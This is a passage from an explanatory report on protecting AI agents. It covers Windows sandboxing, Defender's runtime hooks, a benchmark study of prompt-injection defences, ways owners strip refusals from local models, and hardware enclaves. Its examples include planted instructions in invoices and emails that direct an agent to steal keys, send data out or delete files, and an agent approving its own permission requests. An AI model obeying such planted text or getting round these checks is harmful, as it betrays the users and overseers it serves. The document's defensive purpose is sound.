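- Network: whether the program may connect to other computers, and to which ones.
- User interface: whether the program may open windows or use the clipboard.

Petri's *How Microsoft Execution Containers Define Boundaries for AI Agents* adds that users can restrict an agent's access to the browser, screen capture and location data.

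The agent can't change its own policy. Microsoft's announcement of the finished version, *Microsoft Execution Containers*, gives the example of a coding agent that updates a website. The agent may change the website's files but only read the live server's configuration. If the model tries to change the configuration as a shortcut, the attempt should fail.

#### How Windows enforces the policy

*MXC Internals* (Holmwood, 2026) traces the process through the June source code. By default, MXC gives the program a restricted identity called an AppContainer, which starts with almost no access. MXC then grants this identity access to the folders in the policy. On some versions of Windows, it does this by editing the permissions on the user's folders, and has to reverse the edits afterwards.

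In this default method, MXC creates the program in a suspended state and attaches the clipboard and other interface restrictions before letting it run. MXC also gives the program a fresh set of environment variables, so it does not inherit the account keys that developers often store there.

#### From processes to small virtual machines

The same policy format works with several kinds of isolation.

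| Isolation | What separates the agent from the user | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Process | A restricted identity in the user's own session | It shares the kernel with everything else on the computer |
| Session | A separate Windows account, with its own clipboard and input | The user's folders have to be shared with it |
| Linux container | A Linux environment inside Windows | It suits only tools that run on Linux |
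| Micro-VM | A small virtual machine with its own kernel | It is still experimental and uses more memory |

Process isolation is the quickest option and suits short jobs, such as running code that a model has just written. However, the isolated program still shares a kernel with the rest of the system, so a kernel flaw might let it escape. A small model is unlikely to find such a flaw, but an attacker could supply a ready-made program that exploits one.

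A micro-VM makes escape harder because the program would also have to break through the hypervisor, the software that separates virtual machines. The reference notes *Microsoft eXecution Container (MXC)* cite documentation for one micro-VM option that lists a start-up time of about a tenth of a second and memory use of about 100 MB. A model running inside would need several gigabytes more for its weights. Neither method helps if an attacker already controls the operating system, a problem that hardware enclaves try to address.

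#### Learning what a program needs

Developers rarely know every file a tool opens, so a strict policy can easily break the tool. MXC has an audit mode that runs a trusted tool, records what the tool accesses and produces a policy from the record. The sandbox is off during that run, and CodeReport Global's *Microsoft MXC 1.0* (2026) warns developers never to use the mode with untrusted code.

Audit mode works best for a tool that does the same thing every time. An agent's actions change with the prompt, so a policy built from Monday's recording may leave out a folder the agent needs on Tuesday. It may also allow access to something the agent shouldn't have opened on Monday, so someone has to read the policy before using it.

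#### The preview warning and the finished version

Microsoft (2026) warned in the project's description that some of the policies the early version generated were "overly permissive" and that "no MXC profiles should be treated as security boundaries currently". On Windows, the preview could not yet exclude a particular folder from an agent's access or filter connections by destination. InfoQ's *Windows Platform Security and the Race to Secure AI Agents* describes the lack of connection filtering as important because attackers who take over an agent often use it to steal data.

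Microsoft released version 1.0 on 7 October 2026. According to the notes on MXC, Microsoft had removed the warning the day before, and the documentation by then described excluded folders as working on Windows. But removing the warning did not itself change any of the sandboxes, and the notes still recommend treating MXC as protection against accidents rather than a determined attacker.

That reading seems sensible for now. Holmwood explains how the isolation works but did not test it, and CodeReport Global points out that general availability is not a security certification. In an online discussion of the release, one person claimed to have escaped the sandbox but gave no evidence when asked.

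#### Company control

Two days after the release, Millward (2026) reported in *Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy* that companies would "soon" be able to manage these containers through Intune. By 20 November, this feature was in private preview, according to Nair (2026) in *MXC Containment Policies To Control AI Agent Permissions And Access*. An administrator can set a folder to "deny", "read-only" or "read-write" for one known agent or for all known agents that support MXC.

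Windows applies these policies only when an agent that supports MXC requests a container. A home-made Python script that never requests one would keep all the user's permissions. To restrict such scripts too, a company would have to block unapproved programs or sandbox the scripts itself.

### Which part of the agent is in the sandbox?

The runtime, the agent program and its tools are often separate programs, so a sandbox may contain only some of them. Suppose a user runs Ollama in a container with no network connection and no access to personal files. The model can still write a tool call to email a private document to a stranger. The call is text, so it leaves the container as part of the model's normal answer. The agent program, which runs outside the container with the user's full permissions, then reads the document and sends it.

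Confining the runtime protects against a different attack. If a malicious model file exploits a memory flaw in llama.cpp, the attacker's code is confined to the container. Confining the tools limits what a planted instruction can achieve, but a malicious file could still take over an unconfined runtime. An agent that loads downloaded models and reads outside documents needs both protections.

MXC can contain a single tool, the agent program or the whole agent. GitHub's Copilot command-line agent uses MXC for the code it generates and runs. Microsoft describes a similar arrangement in which the agent runs in the user's session while its tool calls and code run in containers. If the agent program edits files with its own code, the containers don't restrict those edits, which happen outside them.

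MCP servers can also run in a separate Windows session under an agent account. According to Microsoft, this covers the servers that come with Windows and those that developers package in certain ways. Servers distributed as MCP bundles, another common format, can't yet run in such a session. Two servers that offer the same tool may therefore have very different access to the user's files.

### Sandboxes on other platforms

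Phones confine every app by default, while computers leave most programs unconfined unless a developer or user sets up a sandbox.

| Platform | Usual boundary | Is the runtime inside? | Are the tools inside? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows | An MXC container, if the developer uses one | Only if the developer puts it there | Only those the developer puts there |
| macOS | App Sandbox for App Store apps, Seatbelt for some agents | Yes, if it is part of the confined app | Yes, if the confined app starts them |
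| Linux | Bubblewrap, Landlock or a container, if someone sets it up | Only if someone puts it there | Only those started inside |
| Android and iOS | One sandbox per app | Yes, or in a system service | Yes, except functions that belong to other apps |
| Web page | The browser's limits on pages | Yes, in the page or a confined browser process | Yes, though the page can contact its own server |

#### macOS and Linux

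Apple requires a sandbox for apps in the Mac App Store, but not for software from elsewhere. macOS still prompts the user before an unsandboxed program reads the Documents or Downloads folder. If the user approves this for Terminal, scripts the user starts there normally get the same access.

Developers of command-line agents can use Seatbelt, the mechanism underneath Apple's sandbox. OpenAI's Codex does this on a Mac, according to Holmwood. Seatbelt restricts file access well but can't filter connections by hostname, so MXC's documentation suggests sending traffic through a proxy that checks the destination. If the sandbox allows connections only to the proxy, a program can't bypass it to connect elsewhere.

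Linux offers several mechanisms that developers can combine. Bubblewrap gives a program its own view of the file system, containing only chosen folders. Landlock lets a program give up access to files, for itself and for everything it starts, and seccomp restricts which kernel functions it can call. Codex uses Landlock and seccomp on Linux. Programs restricted in these ways still share the computer's kernel, as they do under process isolation on Windows. InfoQ describes stronger options, including micro-VMs and gVisor, which puts a second kernel between the program and the real one.

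Anthropic's desktop agent, Claude Cowork, takes a heavier approach and runs inside a complete Linux virtual machine with a list of permitted network addresses. Codex and Cowork normally use cloud models, but the same boundaries would work with a local one. An advantage of a local model is that its sandbox may need no network access, whereas a cloud agent must at least reach its provider.

#### Phones and browsers

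On Android, each app runs under its own system account and can't read another app's private files. iOS apps are similarly confined, and they can't start a command shell or any other separate program. If an app contains a small model, the runtime, the agent loop and the app's own tools all run inside that app's sandbox, which is better protection than most laptop agents have.

Phone sandboxes restrict network access much less than they restrict access to data. An app can normally connect to any server without asking the user, so an agent in a notes app could send those notes anywhere. The sandbox would still protect photos and messages that the app has no permission to read.

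A web page is confined more tightly than most apps because it can't read the disk or pages on other sites. The separate sandbox around Chrome's built-in model protects the computer if malicious text exploits a flaw in the runtime, but it doesn't limit what the page's code does with the model's answer.

### A policy for sorting invoices

Suppose an employee uses a small agent to sort supplier invoices on a Windows laptop. The agent reads each file, works out the supplier and moves the file into a matching subfolder. It loads the model into its own process, so the whole job can run offline. In words, the policy could be:

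- The agent may read and change files in C:\Invoices and its subfolders.
- It may read, but not change, its own program files and the model's weights.
- It may not open any other personal files.
- It may not make network connections.
- It may not open windows or use the clipboard.

Now suppose one invoice contains hidden text with three instructions, and the model follows them all.

The first is to read the employee's SSH key, a file that can give whoever holds it access to other computers. The key is in the employee's profile folder, which is not in the policy, so Windows refuses to open it. The model can try a different command, but the new command has the same permissions.

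If the model tries to send an invoice to an unknown server, Windows blocks the connection. It would also block the connection if the model wrote its own upload program, because programs started inside the model's container have the same restrictions.

The third is to delete the invoices, and this succeeds. In the code Holmwood examined, permission to change a folder includes permission to delete its contents. Removing that permission would break the agent, since moving a file out of a folder requires the right to delete it from there. Windows gets the same kind of request whether the employee asked for a clean-up or a fraudster wrote the instruction, so a sandbox can't distinguish wanted from unwanted actions inside its boundary.

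Giving the agent read-only access to the original folder and having it copy each invoice into a second one can reduce the damage, because it can then delete the copies but not the originals. This takes up more disk space, and someone has to clear out the originals later. The model can also still change the bank details on a copy, which could cost the company money if an accountant pays from it.

#### When the task needs a connection

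The policy is weaker if the agent uses Ollama instead of loading the model itself. The agent then needs permission to connect to Ollama on the same computer, and Ollama stays outside the container with its own network access. The company would have to switch off Ollama's cloud features to be sure the invoices stay on the laptop.

Access to an online accounting service is harder still to limit. The agent needs a connection and an account, and once it has both, the sandbox can't control what it does with them. CodeReport Global makes this point about services such as GitHub, where a sandbox can block the connection but can't decide whether a logged-in account should be allowed to make changes. The accounting service has to set those limits, for instance by giving the agent an account that can add invoices but not approve payments. Another option is to check each tool call before it runs.

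### Separate accounts for agents

Computers have long used accounts to keep people's files apart, and the same method can separate an agent from its user. Microsoft (2025) announced that Windows would give agents their own accounts, without administrator rights, and a workspace with its own desktop. The feature was off by default and controlled by a setting labelled "Experimental agentic features". MXC's session isolation also uses separate accounts.

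The agent's account can't open the user's profile folder by default. It also can't access passwords and other secrets that Windows encrypts for the user. Logs are also clearer because the agent's actions appear under its own account.

The user has to share folders with the agent before it can do anything useful, and it is easy to share too much because sharing a folder also shares everything inside it. Sharing the C: drive, for example, would expose far more than most users intend. Holmwood found that MXC's developers had added a filter that drops requests to share entire drives and important system folders. A comment in the June code describes the filter as an "emergency mitigation" and lists ways around it, such as using a folder's old-style short name. Holmwood could not establish how much of the rest of the computer the agent's account could reach, because the Windows component that controls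 this had not yet been released.

A separate Windows account is also less convenient because the agent is not logged in to the user's websites. This protects the user's website accounts but prevents many of the tasks people want help with. If the user signs the agent in to their email, the separate Windows account no longer protects the messages.

### Asking the user

The user is the obvious person to judge the actions that the sandbox allows. Windows includes a proxy for MCP tools that helps with user consent and keeps records, but in most agents the agent program still decides when to ask the user.

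People often stop reading permission requests. Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012), in *Android Permissions*, studied the list of permissions that Android then showed before installing an app. Only 17% of participants paid attention to it, and only 3% of those surveyed online correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant. Android now makes many of these requests when an app needs the data, so the figures may not apply to current phones.

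Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users of its coding agent approve 93% of permission requests. Most of these requests are probably reasonable, so the figure does not show that users approve them without reading. But someone who has approved dozens of harmless commands has little reason to read the next one carefully.

Frequent approval requests also defeat the purpose of the agent. If the invoice agent asked before moving each of 200 files and the employee spent five seconds on each request, the approvals would take almost 17 minutes. The employee would probably approve everything quickly or turn the requests off.

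A sandbox can make confirmation more useful by reducing the number of questions, since the agent can work freely inside it and ask only when it needs something outside. Anthropic found that sandboxing cut permission requests by 84% in its internal use. In the online discussion of MXC, one developer suggested that agents could start with minimal access and keep working while blocked requests waited on a dashboard. The user could then review several requests at once, although an agent that needs a blocked file may have nothing else to do while it waits.

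Some actions inside the boundary should still require the user's approval because the user can't reverse them. The invoice agent could move files without asking but need approval to delete any. It should request permission to delete listed files rather than general permission to "manage invoices". The agent must also be unable to approve its own requests. If it controls the user's screen, it might click "Approve". Running it in a separate session prevents this because it then has no access to the user's mouse, keyboard or desktop.

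## Can a hijacked agent be stopped before it acts?

A sandbox that lets an agent sort invoices may also let it delete them, because the operating system can't determine which action the user wanted. Security software can be more selective if it checks each step before the agent carries it out. It can search the text the model reads and writes for signs of an attack, as Microsoft Defender does. It can also ignore the wording and check whether the user's request authorises the action.

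Microsoft Defender's inspection already works with several popular agents, but Microsoft's documentation gives no error rates. In a 2026 test of 15 models, strict authorisation stopped every attack, but the agents then completed fewer than a third of their ordinary tasks.

### How Defender inspects an agent

Defender's runtime protection depends mainly on hooks. A hook is a point in an agent's loop where the agent program pauses so that another program can inspect the next step and stop it. Microsoft lists three points at which Defender receives data from the agent:

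- User prompt: what the user has submitted to the agent.
- Tool call: the tool and arguments the model has chosen, before the agent runs the tool.
- Tool response: what the tool returned, before the agent acts on it.

In Microsoft's example, a coding agent opens a project's documentation to answer a question. Hidden text on the page contains an instruction to read a local settings file, a type that often holds passwords, and send its contents to an outside address. Defender finds the instruction in the tool response and blocks the action before any data leaves the device.

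The tool response is the best place to look for planted instructions, because text from strangers usually enters there. Checking the tool call is the last chance to prevent harm, but the call may contain nothing suspicious. An email to a thief looks much like an email to a new customer, so if Defender misses the planted instructions in the response, it may have little basis for blocking the call.

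*Stopping Prompt Injection at the Endpoint*, a practitioner's account of the preview version, shows how GitHub Copilot's command-line agent connects to Defender. The agent's settings contain hooks at five points: the three above, the start of a session, and when the agent stops. At each point, the agent starts a small Defender program and gives it 12 seconds to run. The settings run this program only if it is in Defender's folder. Otherwise, no scan takes place and the agent presumably carries on.

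Any such system needs a rule for what happens when the checker doesn't answer. In Copilot Studio, a Microsoft service for building cloud agents, the agent goes ahead with an action if an outside checker doesn't respond within one second. This keeps agents working if the checker fails, but an attacker who could slow the checker down might get an action through unchecked.

#### Audit mode and block mode

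Runtime protection is off by default (Nair, 2026, *Securing AI Agents With Runtime Protection Using Microsoft Defender And Intune*). An administrator can turn it on in audit or block mode. In audit mode, Defender reports a suspected injection but lets the agent continue. In block mode, it stops the action, tells the user in the agent's window and in a Windows notification, and alerts the security team.

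Microsoft recommends starting in audit mode on a few devices, reviewing the alerts for one to two weeks, and reporting any false alarms to Microsoft. Audit alerts have the lowest severity, "Informational", so that analysts don't treat each one as an attack in progress. Audit mode doesn't block real attacks during those weeks.

### Which agents does Defender cover?

When Microsoft launched the feature in June 2026, it worked with two coding agents, Claude Code and GitHub Copilot's command-line agent. Shteinberg said then that support for OpenClaw and OpenAI's Codex was "coming soon". By autumn the hooks also covered GitHub's Copilot app, the coding mode of Claude Desktop, and the Copilot and Claude Code extensions for the code editor VS Code. Microsoft announced on 17 November that it was extending runtime protection for local agents on Windows (*Ignite 2026*, 2026), so the list may have grown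 again.

For some agents without hooks, Defender can inspect the traffic between the agent and the model service. In autumn 2026, it could do this for OpenClaw, two versions of ChatGPT's desktop application, and Ollama Desktop. The method works for agents that reach models through well-known online services, a description that fits Ollama better when it uses a cloud model than when it runs one on the laptop.

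Hooks are part of the agent program, so they should work with any model. If a user switches Claude Code to a local model, the program still pauses at the same points. A home-made agent has no hooks unless its developer adds them, and Defender would also have to support that agent.

| Agent | Inspection through hooks | Inspection of network traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with a cloud model | Yes | Not needed |
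| Claude Code switched to a local model | Probably, because the hooks are in the agent | None, if the model is on the same device |
| Ollama Desktop | No | Supported, but probably only for cloud models |
| Python script that uses Ollama | No | No |
| Application with its own built-in model | No | No, because the model creates no traffic |

Defender's agent inventory lists more products than its runtime protection covers. An administrator who sees an agent in the inventory can't assume that Defender is checking its actions.

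Other security companies offer similar inspection. *AI agents can now face an explicit security verdict before acting* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes Bitdefender's AI Guardian, a free Mac tool that looks for prompt injection, tampered MCP tools and unauthorised access to passwords. CrowdStrike's version reads network traffic on the device, but it only records what it detects without blocking it, according to the company's *Network Inspection*. It also skips file attachments and any event larger than 1 MiB, so it could miss an instruction hidden in a long document.

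### How accurate is it?

Microsoft's documentation does not give the share of attacks that Defender catches or the share of harmless text that it flags, and no independent test seems to have measured either. *Stopping Prompt Injection at the Endpoint* confirms that Defender's program starts when it should, but its author did not attempt an attack and warns against treating the observations as proof of detection. Microsoft provides a test prompt that should trigger an alert, but this only confirms that the feature is on and does not show how it would handle an unfamiliar attack.

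The missing false alarm rate matters because agents produce so much text. Suppose a coding agent makes 200 tool calls in a day, and Defender scans each call and its response. If Defender wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of these 400 texts, the developer would see a false alarm every two or three days. At one in 100, the developer would see four a day, and the company would probably return to audit mode.

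### Can a small model be the inspector?

A language model small enough to run on a laptop could do this inspection. The text would then stay on the device, which would remove one objection to having security software read people's prompts. Chrome's scam detection already uses a small model to judge what a web page is for. But the model inspecting an agent has to read the attacker's text, so the attacker can try to mislead it as well as the agent. It also needs memory that the agent's model may be using.

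Xu and colleagues tested one such inspector in their CapLite study. It is a small model trained to recognise prompt injection, and it comes with AgentDojo, the benchmark that supplied the study's simulated tasks. The study ran this detector and three simpler defences from AgentDojo with eight models, six of which had between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
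|---|---|---|
| None | 16.93% | 47.2% |
| Marking outside text as untrusted | 16.54% | 43.7% |
| Repeating the user's request | 13.04% | 47.6% |
| Injection detector | 3.01% | 26.7% |
| Removing tools the task does not need | 3.04% | 32.7% |

The detector reduced successful attacks from 1,258 to 224, but the agents also completed 43% fewer ordinary tasks. Those tasks contained no planted instructions, so the detector must often have flagged ordinary text as an attack. The two are hard to tell apart because ordinary text can also contain instructions. If an email says "please pay this by Friday", the detector has to determine whether the instruction is meant for the user or the agent.

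These results may overstate both how many attacks the detector would stop and how much it would disrupt ordinary tasks. The attacks all used one standard form of wording, but a real attacker can keep rewriting a message until it gets past the detector. A newer detector might raise fewer false alarms. Still, removing unnecessary tools stopped about as many attacks as the detector did and left more of the agents' work intact, without having to judge whether any text was malicious.

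### Defences that the model writes for itself

Limiting tools is a crude form of authorisation, because an agent that needs to send email can still send it to the wrong person. Researchers have developed several finer methods, in which ordinary code enforces a set of rules for the particular task. Xu and colleagues tested four of them, each of which uses a language model to write the rules:

- Progent has the model write a policy saying which tool calls the request permits, and code checks every call against it.
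- IPIGuard has the model plan the tool calls and how they depend on each other before it reads any outside data, and code then follows that plan.
- DRIFT has the model write the expected sequence of calls and a checklist for their arguments, then checks what the agent does against both.
- CaMeL has the model write a program for the task, which an interpreter runs while tracking where each piece of data came from.

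These defences were designed and tested mainly with large cloud models. A small model that misunderstands the request will write bad rules, and the code will enforce them. For example, if the model writes a Progent policy that allows email to any address, the policy will not block a message to the attacker.

To see how often this happens, Xu and colleagues had each of 15 open-weight models, all but two of them small, both run the agent and write its defence. The benchmark has 97 ordinary tasks. Combining these with the attackers' goals produced 929 attack cases per model. The table also includes the researchers' own defence, CapLite, which doesn't use a model to write its rules.

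| Defence | Successful attacks | Attack success rate | Ordinary tasks completed | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,322 | 16.66% | 59.4% | 28,000 |
| Progent | 676 | 4.85% | 43.8% | 63,400 |
| IPIGuard | 435 | 3.12% | 40.1% | 60,500 |
| DRIFT | 214 | 1.54% | 35.7% | 28,100 |
| CaMeL | 20 | 0.14% | 24.9% | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 0 | 0% | 28.1% | 17,100 |

All four of the earlier defences stopped most attacks but made the agents less useful. Progent's policies were often too loose or too strict. They let attacks through on 14 of the 15 models, yet blocked between 25% and 77% of the changes that the agents tried to make during the attack tests. With Llama 3.1 8B, however, more attacks succeeded with Progent (38) and IPIGuard (71) than with no defence (33).

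DRIFT's average also makes it look more effective than it is. It stopped every attack on four models, but with DRIFT on, those models completed fewer than 10% of their tasks during the attack tests, and an agent that does so little is hard to hijack.

CaMeL fails more safely. If the model writes a program that doesn't run, the task isn't completed, but the attacker gains nothing. With eight of the models, more than 15% of cases ended without a working program. With Granite 4.2 8B the figure was 68%, because the model returned no code. CaMeL prompts the model to repair a faulty program up to ten times, which helps explain why it uses so many tokens.

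A larger model did not reliably write better rules. Within the Qwen3 family, the attack success rate with Progent rose from 3.0% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model to 14.2% for the 32-billion one. The larger models were easier to hijack, and their policies were not good enough to make up for it. Larger models did do better with CaMeL in the Gemma 4 family, where the share of cases without a working program fell from 22.9% for the smallest model to 3.3% for the 12-billion-parameter one.

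### How CapLite authorises an action

CapLite gives the model no role in its rules. Its code sorts the available tools by the verbs in their names and descriptions. A tool that begins with "search" or "read" only looks things up, while "send", "delete" and "pay" mark tools that change something (the researchers call these "writes"). The code blocks any tool whose verbs it does not recognise.

The code also sorts the arguments of each write tool into categories. CapLite treats recipients, amounts, accounts and file identifiers as authority fields because they determine whom or what an action affects. Message text, dates and simple options such as yes or no are separate categories with looser rules.

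For a request q, the code builds a set G(q) of everything the user stated, including email addresses, web addresses, numbers and every run of up to eight words. The main rule is then:

allow a write only if every authority value v in it satisfies v ∈ G(q)

The match must be exact. A request that mentions 100 euros does not authorise a payment of 1 euro, even though "100" contains the digit 1.

#### An email with a hidden recipient

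Suppose a user writes, "Read Priya's latest email and send a summary to maria@example.com." Priya's email quotes an outsider's text, which contains a hidden instruction to send the summary to records@example.net instead. CapLite handles the request in five steps.

1. The model plans the task from the request and the tool descriptions alone. It plans to send one email to maria@example.com and leaves the text to be filled in later. CapLite now fixes this list of writes, so nothing can add to it or change its order.
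2. The model looks up Priya's email and reads the hidden line. Suppose it obeys and tries to send a message to records@example.net. At this stage it may use only tools that look things up, so the code refuses. It would also refuse to open a web address that the user hadn't mentioned, since an attacker could use the address itself to carry data out.
3. CapLite fills any gaps in the plan. Here the recipient is already in place. If the plan had left it open, the model could only have picked from a list of values that also appear in the request, so the outsider's address would not have been on the list.
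4. The model writes the summary.
5. Code compares the recipient with G(q), finds an exact match and sends the email to Maria.

The model has read the hidden line and tried to follow it, but CapLite keeps the attacker's address out of the email's recipient field. The main difference from Defender, which depends on recognising the line as malicious, is that CapLite does not judge the line's wording. Rewriting the line more cleverly would therefore not help the attacker.

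Suppose the user had asked for the summary to go to "Priya's manager", whose address appears only in the email. CapLite can't distinguish a genuine address from a planted one, so it prompts the user to confirm. The protection then depends on how carefully the user checks the address.

### How strong is the evidence for CapLite?

None of the main test's 13,935 attack attempts succeeded. Xu and colleagues tried three other kinds of attack on eight of the models. The first named the exact tools the attacker wanted the agent to use, and failed in all 7,432 attempts. The second told the agent to fetch an attacker's web address. It succeeded in 85 of 168 attempts without a defence and in none with CapLite. The third planted a fake record that matched the user's description of a real one. It succeeded in 49 of 104 attempts without a defence and in none with CapLite.

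These zeros are expected from the design, so they mainly confirm that the code works as intended. The researchers also checked every tool call in 25,452 logged runs against the rules and found no violations.

The researchers tested which parts of the design are necessary. When they removed the final check on authority values, 106 of 7,432 attacks succeeded. When they kept that check but let the model add new writes after reading outside data, 53 succeeded. An attacker can exploit these added writes if the user's request happens to contain the values the attacker needs.

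This second result is relevant to hooks like Defender's, which let a program see the user's prompt and then each tool call. In principle, the program could compare the recipient with the prompt. But ordinary agents choose their actions as they go, so the check would probably let a few attacks through, as it did in the experiment. Nobody has tested this with Defender.

#### What the rules do not cover

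CapLite does not restrict the body of a message. In the example, the hidden line could instead tell the model to write that the supplier's bank account has changed. The email would go to Maria, as the user asked, but with the attacker's account number in it. The attack succeeds if Maria trusts the message and pays. Hidden text can also change dates and times, such as the time of a meeting.

It also does not control what the assistant tells the user. The benchmark has 20 further cases in which the attacker only wants a particular sentence, such as a hotel recommendation, to appear in the agent's answer. The attack success rates exclude these cases, and Xu and colleagues show CapLite repeating the attacker's sentence in one of them.

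The rule guarantees that the user mentioned the recipient, but not that the recipient is the right one. If a request names both a colleague and a competitor, the model could still pick the wrong address.

CapLite also relies on tools doing what their descriptions say. A malicious MCP server could offer a tool called "get_weather" that deletes files, and CapLite's verb rule would classify it as harmless. The rule matched a separate language model's labels on all 74 tools in the AgentDojo benchmark, but those tools have clear, accurate names.

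The same rule makes CapLite a poor fit for coding agents. Its published lists of verbs don't include "run" or "execute", so it would probably block a tool called "run_command". Adding the verb would not help much, because the agent could then run only commands that the user had already typed. CapLite suits an assistant with a fixed set of tools for email, calendars and payments, while Defender's hooks mainly cover coding agents.

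### Why do most ordinary tasks fail?

Agents using CapLite completed 28.1% of ordinary tasks on average, compared with 59.4% for undefended agents. The loss is greatest with the most capable small models. Qwen3.5-9B completed 93.8% of the tasks without a defence and 27.8% with CapLite, a drop of more than two-thirds.

Xu and colleagues sorted 1,046 failures by their main cause. In 43%, the model's initial plan left out a necessary change or included the wrong one. The model has to plan before it can look at anything, which is hard for a request such as "pay every bill in this folder". That request needs one payment per bill, and the model has to list the payments before it knows how many bills there are. In another 38%, nothing stopped the agent but it got the task wrong, most often by answering a question incorrectly.

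Only 8% of the failures happened mainly because CapLite asked the user to confirm a value. The test counted these as failures because nobody was there to answer, so real users would complete slightly more tasks.

Whether CaMeL or CapLite is the better choice depends on the model. With Gemma 4 12B, CaMeL completed 53.6% of ordinary tasks and CapLite 41.2%, and neither let an attack through in the main test. CaMeL's programs can repeat a step for each item they find, which CapLite's fixed plans can't do. With Granite 4.2 8B, which rarely produced a program, CapLite completed 27.8% of ordinary tasks and CaMeL 9.3%.

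Speed may also determine which defence is practical on a laptop. At 300 tokens per second, counting both input and output, the average task would take about a minute with CapLite and more than five minutes with CaMeL, which is slow enough that many users would turn it off.

For now, the strict defences make the most sense where a wrong action is expensive and the tasks are simple, such as paying a named supplier a stated amount. An assistant that only drafts text for the user to check gains little from them. All these results come from one benchmark, so success rates on a company's own tasks could be quite different.

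### Can the model refuse by itself?

Developers train most language models to refuse certain requests, such as writing malware. Whoever controls a device can change a local model running on it, while users of a model run by a cloud provider can only try to persuade it to comply.

The easiest way to get around a model's refusals is to download an "uncensored" copy. People publish these for open-weight models, and the two models in which Düzgün found hidden trojans were among them. An owner can also train the model further on examples of obedient answers, or edit the weights to weaken the patterns that lead to a refusal. Without changing the weights, the owner can rewrite the model's standing instructions, or write the first words of its answer, such as "Certainly, here is", so that it continues from there. The runtime loads a modified file like any other, and no provider is there to notice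 the changes.

Another limit of refusal training is that it targets harmful requests, while a prompt injection may contain a request that is harmless in itself, such as sending a summary by email. The model has to notice that the instruction came from a web page rather than the user, and small models do this inconsistently.

In the CapLite study, the success rate of attacks on undefended agents varied widely with the choice of model. Of 929 attacks, 6 (0.6%) succeeded against Gemma 4 E2B and 357 (38.4%) against Gemma 4 12B, a larger model from the same family. The larger model's greater ability is unlikely to explain the whole difference, since it completed about twice as many ordinary tasks but about 60 times as many attacks. An owner who upgraded from the first model to the second for sensible reasons could weaken security without intending to.

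None of the 15 models resisted every attack, even though nobody had tampered with them. A company could carefully test and approve one model, but the result would no longer apply once an employee loaded another. A check in the agent program is more dependable because it stays in place when the model changes. It can protect a cooperative user from an attacker, but an owner with administrator rights can remove it, and any owner can write an agent without one.

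## Can hardware protect the model, the data and the monitor from a compromised device?

Most of the monitors described so far run under the same operating system as the agent they monitor. For example, Agent Detector gets its list of running programs from Windows, and Defender's hooks start an ordinary program on the same laptop. Malware that controls the kernel can leave a program off that list, change a log entry before it reaches the disk, or stop the monitor.

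An enclave is a hardware-isolated area that even the device's main operating system can't read. It could protect a user's data, a model or a monitor from a compromised system, but it also keeps out security software that runs on that system.

### How an enclave keeps the operating system out

A processor gives programs different levels of privilege. On the Arm chips that most phones use, apps run at the lowest level and the kernel runs one level higher, according to Google's *AVF architecture*. A hypervisor, which separates virtual machines, can run above the kernel. Android's hypervisor is pKVM (protected kernel-based virtual machine).

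pKVM keeps track of which virtual machine owns each page of memory, a page being a small block of fixed size. When a program reads from memory, the processor consults tables that pKVM controls. If the page belongs to a protected virtual machine that hasn't shared it, Android's kernel can't read it. Google's *Protected Virtual Machine Firmware* describes this restriction as holding even if an attacker has compromised Android.

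Android still starts the virtual machine and supplies its memory and processor time. A compromised system can therefore shut an enclave down, even though it can't read what is inside.

### What attestation establishes

A company can't rely on an enclave in a distant device without evidence that the enclave is real, since malware could pretend to be one. Attestation provides cryptographic evidence of which software and hardware are running. Suppose a company wants to send an account key to an assistant in a protected virtual machine on an employee's phone. Based on Google's *VM Remote Attestation*, the process would work roughly like this:

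1. As the phone starts, its early software builds a chain of certificates that describes each stage. The chain begins with a secret in the chip, and the manufacturer has registered the matching public key in advance.
2. The company sends the virtual machine a random number, called a challenge.
3. The virtual machine obtains a certificate that contains the challenge and lists the software packages it has loaded, with a hash of each one's code. The certificate also shows whether every stage started in normal mode, as opposed to a debugging mode.
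4. The company checks that the signatures lead back to a registered device, that the challenge is the one it just sent, and that the hashes match the software it expects.
5. If everything matches, the company encrypts the account key so that only this virtual machine can read it, and sends it.

The challenge prevents an attacker from reusing an old certificate. A phone that fails the check doesn't get the key, so the company doesn't need to know what is wrong with it. Google strongly recommends that manufacturers support this kind of attestation from Android 15 onwards, so not every phone will have it.

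The company now knows which packages the virtual machine loaded, but not whether they are free of flaws. A runtime with a memory flaw like those in llama.cpp still has the expected hash, so it passes the check, and an attacker can exploit the flaw afterward. The certificate describes only the virtual machine and the software that started it, so the rest of Android could be compromised, and the person using the phone might not be the employee.

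#### A genuine model can still take the wrong action

Software in an enclave could also compute a hash of the model file. A company that knew the correct hash could then tell whether someone had replaced the model or edited its chat template, but not whether the developer had trained a backdoor into the original weights.

A matching hash also can't be used to predict what the model will do next, which depends on the text it reads. Every model in the CapLite tests carried out some planted instructions, and each would have had the correct hash. A company that wants to prevent such attacks has to check the model's actions as well as its hash.

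### Android's on-device AI seal

On 7 October 2026, Google announced an enclave for AI called on-device AI seal, or AISeal. Ang and Jiang (2026), in *Android's Next-Gen Enclave for On-Device AI*, explain that personal assistants may connect information from a user's emails, messages, calendar and apps. Anyone who broke into that collection would learn far more than they could from a single app.

AI seal puts this data in a protected virtual machine on top of pKVM. Three kinds of service can share it:

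- Databases, which store and index the user's personal information in encrypted form. Google currently uses its AppSearch software, but phone makers can substitute their own.
- Inference, which would run a model inside the enclave through a future connection to AICore.
- Agents, which combine the data with the model's output to carry out tasks.

In Google's example, an assistant searches the database and has the model summarise the user's schedule. Controls on outgoing data are meant to let only the finished answer back into Android. The example depends on the connection to AICore, which Google still described as a future feature. Until it exists, an assistant that uses AICore's model would presumably have to send personal data to the model from outside the enclave.

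Sharing one virtual machine saves memory and battery power, but the services then depend on access controls inside it to stay separate. An attacker who took over an agent in the enclave might reach the database more easily than malware outside could.

There is good evidence that the hypervisor is strong. Google's *Android’s pKVM Becomes First Globally Certified Software* (2025) reports that pKVM achieved SESIP Level 5 certification after an evaluation by the testing laboratory Dekra. This level includes demanding penetration tests, meant to show that a product can resist skilled, well-funded attackers who may have inside knowledge. But the certification came more than a year before AI seal and covers the hypervisor, not the databases, agents and outgoing controls that run on top of it.

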